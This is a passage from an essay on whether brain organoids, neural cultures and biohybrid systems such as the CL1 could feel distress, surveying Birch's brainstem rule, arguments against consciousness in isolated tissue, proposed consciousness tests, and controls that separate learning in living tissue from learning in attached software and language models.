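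The same test could be given to a software controller, but a designer could easily build one that passes. If the controller's goal is to minimize the total of *m* over time, the total still to come after a collision is 10 × *m*. The controller would therefore give up as many as 10 points for a reset immediately after the collision, fewer than 5 seven steps later, and none when *m* is zero. This is the pattern expected of relief-seeking, but it follows arithmetically from the goal. The result would deserve attention only if nobody had given the controller this goal or trained it to behave as if it had that goal.

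A culture that passed every step would be a much stronger candidate for distress than one that has only learned to play Pong. It would have a lasting state that it gives up rewards to end, and neither a reflex nor simple disturbance of its connections would readily explain all the results. The remaining alternative is an unfelt teaching signal, which could lead the culture to make the same trade-offs as felt relief would.

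## Whether the living tissue could feel anything

A culture that gave up rewards to end some internal state would be in distress only if the tissue could feel. Behaviour alone can't show whether it can, and most neural tissue has no way to act. What would living tissue need in order to have any experience, and how could anyone test for experience in tissue that cannot act?

Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, note that researchers have no widely accepted way to tell whether an organoid is conscious, but most are confident that today's organoids are not. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that a panel agreed on this unanimously, using definitions of consciousness that involve making and keeping memories. The conclusion is probably right, but memory is a poor standard for distress, because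 someone with amnesia severe enough to forget a conversation within minutes can still be in pain.

### Size and other reasons for doubt

A CL1 culture shouldn't be dismissed just because it probably has fewer neurons than a bee. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, points out that some organoids already have about as many neurons as a bee, and that researchers are aiming for ten million. A large number of neurons doesn't guarantee feeling either. The human cerebellum has 69 billion neurons and the cortex 16 billion, yet a person born without a cerebellum can have normal mental development apart from problems with movement.

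Birch takes other reasons for doubt more seriously. Neuroscientists have experimented on small pieces of living cortex for many years without anyone suggesting that the pieces might suffer, so anyone who worries about an organoid should be able to say how it differs from those pieces. Organoids outside a host animal also lack a proper blood supply, though laboratories are trying to provide one by joining them to blood vessel organoids. They also have no working brainstem, the stalk that connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord.

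### The brainstem rule

Birch builds a rule on that last point. Suppose an organoid develops a functioning brainstem, or grows connections into one, and this brainstem regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Birch would then treat the organoid as a "sentience candidate", meaning that the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

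1. A person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing.
2. This is at least partly because the brainstem controls arousal, without which the rest of the brain cannot keep up coordinated activity.
3. On one serious view, the top of the brainstem does more than switch experience on. It produces a basic form of it.
4. Regulated arousal and sleep-wake cycles are good evidence that this machinery is working.
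5. Taking away the body, while leaving the brainstem working, would not certainly end experience.
6. So an organoid with such a brainstem might be sentient, however small it is.

Doctors already rely on the first premise. Birch says that, in practice, the clinical tests for brain death look for a permanent loss of brainstem function, not the death of every cell, and that surgeons may then remove organs from a registered donor. People argue about whether the loss is permanent in a particular patient, but hardly anyone argues that the patient might still feel something if it is.

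Brain death shows that people need a brainstem in order to feel, but not that a brainstem is enough. The rule therefore depends heavily on the third premise, which comes from neuroscientists such as Bjorn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms. Some of their evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most of the cerebral hemispheres missing but much of the brainstem intact. Merker spent time with several of these children and described them as awake, smiling and responsive to familiar people. Critics reply that some cortex often survives, and that a smile may not express a feeling. Birch needs only the claim that Merker could be right, because the rule identifies candidates for sentience, not confirmed cases.

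Under the sleep-wake premise, a cycle counts as evidence only if it comes from brainstem tissue that controls how active and responsive the rest of the system is. A daily rhythm alone is not enough, because plants have one too and a timer could impose one on tissue in a dish.

To support the premise about the body, Birch imagines removing a person's body bit by bit while keeping the brainstem and the tissue around it working. Nobody could be confident that the person had stopped feeling at any point in the process. An organoid with a working brainstem would be a similar system, though built up from tissue. Unlike the organoid, however, the person's brain developed in a body, which weakens the comparison.

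Birch also extends the rule to artificial substitutes for a brainstem, which the equipment in a hybrid system could supply. But the extension needs a different defence. If the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem, itself produces feeling, then software that only switches cortical cells between quiet and active periods doesn't replace it. Such software would be a concern mainly if the brainstem just activates the cortex and the cortical tissue is already organised well enough to feel once activated. Nothing suggests that a flat layer of cells in a CL1 is organised that well.

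### If feeling comes from the cortex

Birch lists five views of what sentience requires and thinks researchers should treat all of them as realistic. The last column of the table shows which tissue would be most worrying under each view.

| What sentience requires | Animals that could have it | Tissue to worry about first |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms found only in primates, for example in the prefrontal cortex | Primates | Human prefrontal tissue with mature circuits |
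| Mechanisms found only in the mammalian neocortex | Mammals | Cortical organoids |
| The neocortex, or a structure in other animals that does the same work | Mammals, birds and perhaps others | Cortical organoids whose circuits do that work |
| Integrating circuits below the cortex, especially in the midbrain | Vertebrates | Midbrain and brainstem organoids |
| Those circuits, or others that do the same work | Vertebrates, insects and perhaps others | Midbrain organoids, or any tissue that does that work |

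People who trace feeling to the midbrain, as Merker does, worry about more animal species than people who trace it to the cortex. But they have little reason to worry about organoids, most of which are cortical. To be consistent, someone who confidently denies that fish feel pain because they have no neocortex should take cortical organoids a bit more seriously than Merker does.

This doesn't make present cortical organoids candidates for sentience. Even theorists who locate experience in the cortex generally accept that, in people, the brainstem has to activate it, and current organoids have nothing that does this. Their theories also require particular mechanisms, not just the right kind of cell. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, for example, thinks that information becomes conscious when a widespread network makes it available to many parts of the brain at once, and an organoid of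 a single region has few parts that could share information.

Integrated information theory, developed mainly by Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to, roughly, how far the present state of a whole system constrains its past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. On the full version of the theory, any system with enough of this causal integration has some experience, with or without a brainstem. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, report that Christof Koch, one of the theory's main advocates, thinks some organoids would probably reach a level that indicates consciousness. But the theory also allows for experience in thermostats, and Birch notes that it would apply to kidney organoids as much as to neural ones.

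Birch regards the full theory as too speculative to guide precautions. Croxford and Bayne add that anyone who protects organoids because of the theory should also protect thermostats. That is a good objection to using the theory selectively, but an unwelcome consequence doesn't prove a theory false. A more direct problem for assessing distress is that the theory's developers have not yet explained what makes an experience good or bad, so nobody could tell even from a high score whether an organoid was suffering.

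### Brainstem organoids are not brainstems

Laboratories already grow brainstem organoids. Undark describes month-old ones in Annie Kathuria's laboratory as tufts about a millimetre across. They are named for the types of cell they contain. Birch's rule requires a functioning brainstem, so the name alone does not show that the rule applies to them.

A working brainstem has clusters of neurons that send long fibres up to the thalamus and cortex and release chemicals there, such as noradrenaline and serotonin, which change how large areas respond. It also receives signals about the body, including how much carbon dioxide is in the blood, and sends out signals that control breathing. A millimetre of tissue by itself has no cortex to arouse, no blood to monitor and no lungs to control. Kathuria's assembloid is closer to a working brainstem because it connects brainstem tissue to other regions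 that the tissue could regulate, though it may not do so.

Spontaneous activity cannot show whether the tissue feels anything, because cortical tissue alternates between activity and silence even without a brainstem. Birch describes a 2019 experiment in which Cleber Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded from them every week. The organoids switched between long silences and short synchronised bursts, which became stronger and more frequent with age. A statistical model trained only on brain recordings from premature babies could estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. Birch calls the result a wake-up call. However, the comparison covered similarities but not differences, and the organoids were tiny pieces of a single brain region. Alternating between bursts and silence is also not the same as sleeping and waking.

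Chemicals can move a culture between states too. In 2012, Valérie Hinard and colleagues treated cultures of mouse cortex with a mixture of the transmitters that promote waking. The cells changed from a sleep-like pattern of bursts to a more wakeful pattern, and later changed back. By adding the transmitters, the experimenters briefly did part of the brainstem's work. But if occasional doses from outside counted as the functional equivalent of a brainstem, the rule would cover far too much. The regulating part should respond to the state of the rest of the system and keep adjusting it.

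Researchers could test for this by recording from the brainstem and cortical parts of an assembloid for several days. If the cortical part alternated between two lasting states that differed in how strongly it responded to the same pulse, they could silence the brainstem part for a few hours. The alternation should stop or change, then return when the brainstem part recovers. Silencing another part for the same length of time should not have this effect. An assembloid that passed would come close to meeting Birch's rule, though on Merker's theory it would still matter whether the tissue included a working midbrain.

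### The case against tissue in isolation

Croxford and Bayne argue that neural tissue with no sensory input and no way to act is not a plausible candidate for consciousness, whichever brain regions it contains.

One of their arguments starts from the fact that every system known to be conscious has a brain that developed in a body and interacted with the world. During development, signals from the senses and muscles strengthen some connections and remove others. A child whose congenital cataracts are not removed until after the age of ten will have permanent trouble seeing shapes, but an adult who develops cataracts and has them removed decades later sees normally at once. Croxford and Bayne suspect that a brain without such a history would not acquire the organisation that consciousness needs. They compare a conscious brain without this history to a creature that can read without ever having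 seen a written word. Such a creature is conceivable, but nobody expects to find one.

Dreams and hallucinations do not refute this. A dreaming brain is largely cut off from the world, but it has had years of contact with it. So has the brain of a patient who sees a face when a surgeon stimulates the cortex. If someone cut out that patch of cortex and stimulated it in a dish, there would be no reason to expect this to produce the experience of seeing a face.

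Their other argument starts from the fact that most theories treat experiences as representations, states that stand for something. A state represents something only if something uses it that way. Wind can knock branches together in the rhythm of a Morse code message, but the sounds are a message only if they are part of a system that uses them as one. Similarly, an organoid's activity may look like the activity that represents a hand in a person's brain. But if nothing in the organoid uses that activity to guide or interpret anything, it doesn't represent a hand, just as a plastic model of the cortex doesn't.

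Croxford and Bayne read Merker differently from Birch, which creates a problem for the brainstem rule. On their reading, Merker thinks the midbrain produces experience only when it combines information about the body with information about the surroundings. A midbrain organoid in a dish receives neither kind of information. If they are right, Merker's theory doesn't apply to such an organoid and so can't make it a candidate for sentience, and the rule's third premise fails for isolated tissue.

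The best reply starts from phantom pain, which Birch uses to argue that an organoid could develop the circuits for pain, thirst, hunger or cold without the inputs that normally drive them, and that stray activity could then set them off. People with phantom limbs grew up with a body, but that history can affect their present experience only through the structure it left behind. If genes, chemical signals and spontaneous activity could build enough of that structure in an organoid, it would not matter that the organoid never had a body.

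How much structure an organoid can build in this way is an empirical question. The evidence from cataracts shows that sharp vision needs early visual input, but it doesn't show that experience does, since a child with cataracts is conscious throughout. Reading is also an odd comparison, because it has to be learned, whereas a newborn can already gasp, suck and cry. Basic feelings such as breathlessness may be more like crying. But a newborn has had months of development inside a body, and no known case of feeling comes from tissue that was never part of a body. Croxford and Bayne have the stronger argument about present organoids. Their case is weaker as a claim about all future organoids, and they say they have not ruled those out.

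### What a wire to the world changes

Their conclusion explicitly leaves out organoids connected to a robot or a computer. Such a system might satisfy both of their conditions, and they think there may be a strong case for precaution. So the most detailed argument against organoid consciousness does not cover most hybrid systems.

Some connections between living tissue and a simulation provide the tissue with little. In Zhou and colleagues' odour study, each culture was connected to the simulation for about six days on average and received only one number at a time. A fetus, by comparison, moves, swallows and feels the results for months while its brain is taking shape.

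It is also unclear whether anything in the culture uses the signal as information about odour. The decoder counts spikes and turns the agent, so the part of the system that uses the signal this way could be outside the tissue. Researchers could test whether the tissue uses it by training a culture so that the activity of one group of cells reflects the odour's direction, then blocking the connections from that group to the other cells. If the other cells could no longer adjust to a change in the odour, they had been relying on the signal. This would still be a very minimal kind of representation, and Croxford and Bayne remark that laptops and self-driving cars clearly have representations. Meeting their conditions would remove two arguments against feeling in the tissue, but would not provide an argument for it.

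### Listening for an echo

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who cannot move or speak, and one of their tests requires no cooperation. A magnetic coil on the scalp briefly stimulates the cortex, electrodes record how the activity spreads, and a computer measures how far it can compress the recording. The recording compresses well in deep sleep, when the response tends to be simple or stay local, and poorly in a waking brain, where the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. This measure is called the perturbational complexity index, and in one large validation study a cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious people.

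An electrode array could stimulate an organoid in a dish and record its response, but Croxford and Bayne object that nobody would know how to interpret the score. The cut-off comes from testing people who could say whether they had been conscious, which no organoid can do. A score of 0.4 in tissue the size of a peppercorn might mean something quite different from the same score in a human head. The index also doesn't distinguish a pleasant experience from an awful one.

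### Eight tests with pulses instead of sounds

Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a different approach in the journal *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. According to the Russian broadcaster Channel Five, it consists of eight tests that differ in how complex the processing must be. In *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, Weiler (2026) quotes Melloni as saying that she does not think organoids are conscious now, but can imagine them becoming so in future and wants tests to be ready.

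The idea comes from experiments on hearing. Someone hears the syllables "ba ba ba ba bu" many times. The last syllable differs from those before it, but after enough repetitions the listener learns the pattern and expects the "bu". If the sequence is now "ba ba ba ba ba", all the syllables are the same, but the pattern is broken. In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues found that people's brains still responded to the changed syllable when they were distracted, but only people who noticed the broken pattern showed a brain response to it.

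For an organoid, Melloni and Dehaene replace the sounds with electrical pulses. Experimenters repeat a sequence until the tissue has had a chance to learn it, then change the order and record the activity. They look especially for a response when an expected pulse does not arrive.

A stronger response to a changed pulse is not enough to show that the tissue detected the change, because local fatigue can produce the same result. In a hypothetical example, each pulse from a stimulating electrode leaves the nearby cells 20% less responsive for a few seconds. If electrode A fires four times and then electrode B fires once, the response falls from 1 at the first pulse to 0.51 at the fourth, then returns to 1 at B because the cells near B are not fatigued.

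The broken pattern is harder to explain this way. The experimenters run one session in which four out of five sequences are AAAAB and the rest are AAAAA, and another with the proportions reversed. They compare the tissue's response to the last pulse of AAAAA in the two sessions. The five pulses are identical, so a stronger response where AAAAA is rare suggests that the tissue has learned which sequence is more common.

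Slower fatigue could still produce a false result. Electrode A delivers an average of 4.2 pulses per sequence in the first session and 4.8 in the second, so the cells near it would be slightly less fatigued in the first. Adding six stray A pulses for every ten sequences in the first session, and six stray B pulses in the second, would make the totals equal.

Omitting a pulse avoids the problem of fresh cells, since nothing arrives to excite them, but it can produce a different false positive. In 2007, Greg Schwartz and colleagues found that isolated salamander and mouse retinas respond when a regular series of flashes stops, at about the time the next flash was due. Very few people think that a retina in a dish is conscious. Experimenters could therefore add a session in which the series always ends after four pulses. Tissue that has learned the pattern should stay quiet at the end because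 no expected pulse is missing, while tissue that merely rebounds after a regular rhythm should still respond.

Organoids may be able to do some of this. Undark reports that they can track time, which they would need to do to respond to a missing pulse. If an organoid passed several of the tests, that would suggest it remembers sequences and compares new ones with them. In people, that kind of processing goes with awareness, but it may not in other systems. A short program can store the last ten sequences and report any that differ. Lau and his co-authors' objection to masking also applies here, because distraction weakens the brain's processing of the sounds as well as the listener's awareness of the pattern.

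Scientists also haven't settled on a theory for interpreting such a response. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), which included Dehaene, Melloni, Koch and Tononi, tested Dehaene's theory against integrated information theory in people, and the results contradicted some predictions of each. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) still describe understanding the physical basis of consciousness as a substantial challenge.

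The tests provide even less evidence about valence. A pulse sequence is neither good nor bad for the tissue, and a listener can notice a missing note without minding. A person with a severe toothache might not notice the broken pattern at all. If distress depends on midbrain circuits that do not learn sequences, an organoid could therefore pass all eight tests and be incapable of distress, or fail all eight and be in distress. Passing would still justify testing that tissue for aversion and relief before other tissue.

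### Mice with a human cortex

On 16 September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of mice they had genetically altered so that much of the cortex and hippocampus never developed. Shortly after the mice were born, the researchers placed four human cortical organoids in the empty space. This gave the organoids almost everything that tissue in a dish lacks, including a brainstem, a blood supply and a body. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex* (2026) reports that such mice could help explain brain development and conditions such as autism. The mice contain no electronics, so they are not hybrid systems, but they show what organoid tissue might do in a living animal.

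Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, reports that the altered mice had about half the usual amount of brain tissue, and that the human grafts grew, formed several types of cortical cell and connected with the mouse's nervous system. The grafted mice moved fairly normally but differed from ordinary mice in coordination and working memory. In an analysis of spontaneous behaviour, they fell between ordinary mice and altered mice without grafts.

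Birch's rule does not help here. The mouse has a working brainstem, and Birch says that such mixed animals in general are clearly sentient because the host is. It is harder to say what the human tissue contributes. If feeling needs a cortex, an altered mouse without a graft might feel very little, depending on how much cortex remains, and the grafted mouse might owe much of its capacity for distress to human cells. If the midbrain is enough, both mice could suffer all along, and the graft would change only how the grafted mouse suffers. The mice without grafts resemble the decerebrate animals that Mason and Lavery use as negative controls, so whether they are valid controls or can suffer themselves depends on the same disagreement.

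The published behaviour does not settle whether the living tissue could feel anything. All three groups withdrew from heat and touch in similar ways, which is expected on both views because withdrawal can be a reflex. Lavazza, citing Nita Farahany and Anil Seth, also reports that the grafted mice spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than either of the other groups, and reared up on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually read both as possible signs of anxiety. If a missing cortex alone explained why the grafted mice avoided the centre, the mice with neither a cortex nor a graft should have avoided it at least as much. The graft, or the surgery that delivered it, seems to have affected the mice's behaviour.

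The mice may not have been anxious. A mouse with poor coordination might rear less because it falls over, and might keep to the walls for support. To test this, researchers could give the mice an anti-anxiety drug, as others did with the shocked crayfish, and check that the drug doesn't simply make them move more. They could also silence the graft for an hour and see whether the mice return to the centre. If they do, the human tissue is helping to cause the avoidance. The tissue might feel something itself, send unfelt signals to a mouse midbrain that does the feeling, or disturb the mouse's movements.

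Lavazza is most worried that the usual signs of suffering will become unreliable. A grafted mouse might suffer more than an ordinary one, or suffer as much but lose some of the behaviour that normally reveals it. It might also have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. Because the graft keeps maturing, an assessment in the first month might be wrong by the sixth, so Lavazza recommends repeating it throughout the animal's life. Assessments of organoids in a dish also need repeating because, according to Undark, organoids more than nine months old begin to show some features of cells after birth.

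Even clear distress in a grafted mouse would not show that a cortical organoid in a dish can suffer, because the mouse supplies the arousal, the bodily signals and possibly the feeling itself. But if silencing the graft relieved the distress, and other experiments ruled out clumsiness and ordinary effects on the midbrain as explanations, it would follow that organoid tissue can take part in suffering once it is properly connected. Isolation would then be the main protection for the same tissue in a dish, and engineers remove that isolation when they build a hybrid system.

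## Telling the tissue's response from the software's

Connecting tissue to a computer ends the tissue's isolation but makes the system's behaviour harder to interpret. If a robot steered by a neural culture starts to avoid a place where it was damaged, the cause may be a change in its neurons or only in its software.

### Organoids that "read" Braille

In October 2026 a team at the University of Bristol published a study of brain organoids that seemed to read Braille. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, a preprint by Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), describes the method. A robot arm slid a soft touch sensor across each of the 26 letters, ten times at each of five depths. Software divided each of the 1,300 recordings into eight regions and converted each region into pulses for one of the eight electrodes touching an organoid at FinalSpark. The number,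 strength, width and delay of the pulses depended on the sensor's readings. Another program counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second, and a classifier (machine-learning software that sorts data into categories) used the eight counts to identify the letter.

The classifier was right about 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three. Guessing would give about 4%. But the classifier also reached 82% when Liu and colleagues gave it the pulse settings directly, without an organoid. A single organoid therefore lost some of the information in the pulses, and it took three to match the accuracy the classifier reached without any. The system ran in an open loop, so the organoids never received feedback. Liu says in *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026) that the team "did not demonstrate learning or long-term changes in the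 organoids".

The organoids seemed to help when Liu and colleagues added noise. Depending on the type of noise, accuracy was between 68% and 83% with three organoids and between 55% and 67% without any. However, they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the organoids never processed it. The higher accuracy more likely came from redundancy, because three organoids give the classifier three different versions of each letter, while the pulse settings give it only one. The researchers could check this by giving the classifier three copies of the pulse settings, each with its own noise.

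The system as a whole identified letters, but the organoids only passed on the pulses in an altered form. The classifier did the identifying.

### Cultures used as a fixed reservoir

Engineers call this arrangement reservoir computing. They feed an input into a complicated network and train only a simple readout to interpret the network's response. The network can be living or simulated.

In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) stimulated cultures of mouse cortical neurons in patterns shaped like the ten digits on an electronic clock. They then trained a software readout to identify the digits from spikes recorded away from the stimulated area. It identified about 71% of them. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the spikes, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to chance, so the cultures' activity did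 carry information about the digits. However, the readout did roughly as well with a simulated network in place of the culture. It worked best with only the first five milliseconds of activity, about the time a signal takes to cross one synapse.

The cultures also changed from day to day. When Ciampi and colleagues trained a new readout each day, accuracy stayed between 69% and 73%. When they kept the readout from the first day, it fell to 46% on the second day and 37% on the third. Someone who saw only the retrained system's scores would have missed this change in the tissue. Retraining the software could likewise hide a change that matters to welfare.

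A reservoir can also improve with use. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* describes a speech-recognition system whose accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after its organoids were trained. In the original 2023 experiment, Hongwei Cai and colleagues gave some organoids a drug that blocks changes at synapses, and those organoids did not improve. This is good evidence that the tissue had changed, but the training involved no reward or punishment, so the improvement does not suggest that the organoids were avoiding anything.

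### Who is playing Doom?

In the Braille and digit studies, it is clear which part learned. The demonstration in which a CL1 played the 1993 shooting game Doom is much harder to interpret, because the software on both sides of the cells was learning too. According to the independent researcher Sean Cole's notes to the public code (Cole, in *doom-neuron*), a standard learning algorithm trains both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder learns which pulses to send for each situation in the game, and the decoder learns which action to take for each pattern of spikes.

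Scientific American reports that this hybrid outperformed the algorithm alone, which suggests the cells contributed. But adding a source of variation can help a learning algorithm by making it try more actions, so the comparison should also include an artificial component of similar complexity.

Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, drew attention to Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it learns to play the game by itself. In Cole's notes, the remark applies to an optional, more complex decoder. The decoder in the published footage only takes a weighted sum of the spike counts.

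Cole's code can also replace the spike counts with random numbers or zeros. He says the system learns nothing in either case and concludes that the CL1 is doing the learning. That doesn't follow, because the encoder could have learned to play by sending signals through cells that never changed. Similarly, a player stops improving if someone unplugs the controller, even though the controller was never learning the game. The test with zeros is even less informative, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero for every action, whatever the system has learned.

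Cole also froze the encoder and still saw improvement, which is better evidence, but he gives no figures, and the decoder can still learn under the default settings.

Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, ran the same controls without any living cells. On the main computer, the simulated player passed a set score in 27% of episodes with the signal intact, 7% with random numbers and 8% with zeros. Buntz reasonably concludes that the decoder was not ignoring its input, and says that a software-only test can't show whether neurons learn. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the code, presents the controls as a way to test whether the neurons are "genuinely learning". The result exposes a weakness in that test, because a system with no neurons produced the pattern that was supposed to indicate learning.

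Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs warns in Scientific American against saying that the cells "like" playing Doom, and compares this to asking whether a computer likes its reward function. He is right that the demonstration isn't evidence of liking, but his comparison doesn't show whether living cells are any more capable of feeling than a program.

### Controls that locate the learning

In *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) use the title term only for systems in which the tissue's activity changes what the AI learns, the AI influences the tissue, and both measurably adapt. The Bristol system would not qualify. Systems that do qualify are the hardest to assess, because either the tissue or the AI could be responsible for what the whole system has learned.

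An invented example shows how experimenters could tell whether a response comes from the tissue or the software. Two hybrid systems each steer a simulated robot left or right at a junction. One side leads to irregular pulses, and a signal indicates which one. After training, both systems avoid the pulses 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In system A the software did almost all the learning, and in system B the tissue did.

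| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system after training | 80% | 80% |
| Replace the tissue's activity with noise | 50% | 50% |
| Replace the tissue with recordings of its responses before training | 79% | 52% |
| Repeat the training with the encoder and decoder frozen | 51% | 78% |
| Repeat the training with scrambled feedback to the tissue | 80% | 51% |
| Swap in an untrained culture | 58% | 51% |
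| Let only the software adapt to the new culture | 79% | 54% |

The Doom control uses noise, which lowers both systems' scores to chance because both send their signals through the tissue. The control therefore can't distinguish the two systems.

The recordings are more useful. Before training, the experimenters record how the tissue responds to every pattern of pulses that the encoder can send. After training, they disconnect the tissue and play back the recorded response to each pattern the encoder sends. The software still receives a response, but without any change that training made in the tissue. System A's performance barely changes, while system B loses nearly everything it learned.

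Freezing the encoder and decoder has the opposite effect, because only the tissue can then adapt. Zhou and colleagues kept both fixed during each learning phase of their odour study. When experimenters scramble the feedback, the tissue receives the same pulses at times unrelated to its choices, while the software still receives the correct scores. System A then learns as before, but system B does not.

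Swapping in a new culture can wrongly suggest that the original tissue had learned. System A's score drops to 58% even though its tissue learned nothing, because its decoder had adjusted to the peculiarities of one culture. Ciampi and colleagues' fixed readout failed for a similar reason when their cultures changed. A swap distinguishes the two systems only if the software has a chance to adapt to the new culture.

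In a third system, freezing the software might lower the score to 50%, and so might replacing the tissue with recordings. Removing either part's contribution would then eliminate all 30 percentage points above chance, so the learning could not be divided into one share for the cells and another for the software. Barros and colleagues call systems "codependent" if neither part can complete the task without the other.

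Experimenters would need to repeat the tests for each indicator. A robot might have an electronic damage sensor, a pessimistic mood stored in software and a neural culture that learns to avoid harm. It would seem to meet three indicators, but no part of it would meet more than one. A cluster of indicators in an animal is persuasive because they all belong to the same nervous system. Even if the tests showed that the tissue was learning, that wouldn't be enough to establish feeling, since spinal cords severed from the brain can also learn.

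### Indicators that someone built in or a system copied

Even when investigators know which part meets an indicator, they still face what Birch calls the gaming problem. It arises in two main ways.

A designer can build in the indicator, as with the flying robot whose controller weighed sugar against heat. The designer can do this without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to last longer has good reason to make it protect a damaged leg.

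A system can also learn to show the indicator from human behaviour. A language model trained on human text can make plausible trade-offs between pain and reward even if nobody intended it to.

In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, tested this in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They told language models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In some versions the highest-scoring option came with a pain penalty, and in others a lower-scoring option came with a pleasure reward. The researchers varied the stated intensity of both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each made at least one trade-off, mostly choosing points until the pain or pleasure passed a certain intensity and then mostly switching. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

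The pain was only a word in the instructions, so nothing happened to a model that accepted the penalty, whereas Elwood's hermit crabs received real shocks. A system that had learned how people write about such choices would probably switch too, so the switch is very weak evidence of feeling. The models that never accepted pain may have learned a different habit in training, such as avoiding any option that mentions harm.

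Later researchers looked for evidence beyond single answers. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared models' stated preferences with their choices in a virtual environment, where some choices had costs. Stated preferences and choices often matched, though more in some models than in others. But the models' answers to a questionnaire about their own welfare changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that should not have mattered. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), Francesca Bianco and Derek Shiller found signals inside a small model, Gemma 2, that tracked the stated pain or pleasure. When they altered these signals, the model's choices shifted.

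This work makes it harder to dismiss the trade-offs as random or superficial, because something inside the model represents the stated pain and affects the choice. But it doesn't show that anything feels bad. A model would need some internal representation of pain to imitate human choices well, just as a novelist needs to keep track of how badly a character is hurt.

The same problem would arise if engineers connected a language model to an organoid and asked it to put the organoid's activity into words. If the model produced "Please stop, this hurts," the engineers could test whether the tissue contributed by giving the model recordings from another organoid, or electrical noise from a dish without cells. If the complaints continued, they came from the model. If they stopped, the tissue's activity affected the wording, but the idea that this activity amounts to pain could still have come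 from the human text the model was trained on.

As a remedy, Birch proposes looking for what he calls deep computational markers. Some theories identify consciousness with a particular way of organising information. In Dehaene's theory, this is a global workspace, which shares information widely. If a system developed a workspace that nobody had built into it, Birch would regard the system as a sentience candidate. A workspace is harder to copy from text than a complaint is, because text contains people's descriptions of their feelings but not the workings of their brains. Its value as evidence of sentience still depends on the theory being right.

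### Dung's case for using animal tests on machines

Leonard Dung argues in *Tests of Animal Consciousness are Tests of Machine Consciousness* (2023) that animal tests can be useful for machines even if a designer can build a machine to pass any test. He compares machines built this way to ad hoc hypotheses in science. Someone can rescue almost any theory by adding an assumption solely to fit an awkward result. Scientists still rely on evidence, but they discount such an assumption because of how it came about.

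Dung would treat machines the same way, first checking whether someone built the machine to pass the test. If nobody did, the best tests for animals should count for machines too. Dung would look for a cluster of abilities that consciousness assists in humans, which experimenters should be able to switch off selectively by masking a stimulus, as they can in people. The machine should also show the human pattern in tasks where conscious and unconscious perception lead to opposite results.

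This is a good answer to the objection that robots can fake indicators, but it works less well for language models. Nobody built them to pass tests of sentience, so they are not ad hoc in the obvious sense, yet they learned from the behaviour of creatures that do pass. Any rule for discounting the indicators machines show would have to cover imitation as well as deliberate design.

For a hybrid system, investigators would have to apply the rule to each part separately. A neural culture has not been trained on text and, unlike a decoder, has no designer who can write a response into it. An unexpected response from a culture is therefore more interesting than the same response from a program. But researchers would still be selecting for the indicator if they screened a culture's pulse settings for signs of aversion, as Zhou and colleagues screened them for learning. They should then test the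 chosen settings for signs they had not selected for.

### Does it matter what the system is made of?

Locating an indicator in the software would count against distress only if software can't feel. Some scientists think it can't. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. On his account, the brain's most basic task is to keep a living body within safe limits, and feelings arise from how it perceives and controls the state of that body. A computer simulation of this process wouldn't produce feelings, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as saying that conscious AI "might not be possible at all", but that it would be unwise to dismiss the idea altogether.

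Others think that a system made of any material can be conscious if its parts interact in the right way. Long and colleagues don't commit to this view, but they consider it a realistic possibility that a global workspace or a similar feature would be sufficient for consciousness, and that AI systems will have such features by about 2035.

The best-known argument for the importance of organisation involves a hybrid. David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If their experience faded along the way, they would at some point insist that they saw bright red while seeing only a pale version of it, despite thinking clearly. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that it would not fade. Seth replies that a chip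 may be unable to do everything a neuron does. A neuron's firing depends on its metabolism and the chemistry around it, so an exact replacement might have to be alive, in which case nobody could build the chip that the thought experiment requires.

If Seth is right, investigators should ignore whatever the software contributes, and the controls in the table become essential. Living tissue would remove one reason for doubt, so a CL1 would be a more serious candidate than an ordinary computer that behaved the same way. But life alone is not enough, since a liver is also alive. On Seth's account, the culture in a CL1 is made of the right material but lacks the task that gives rise to feeling, because it has no body to keep safe and the box regulates its gases and temperature.

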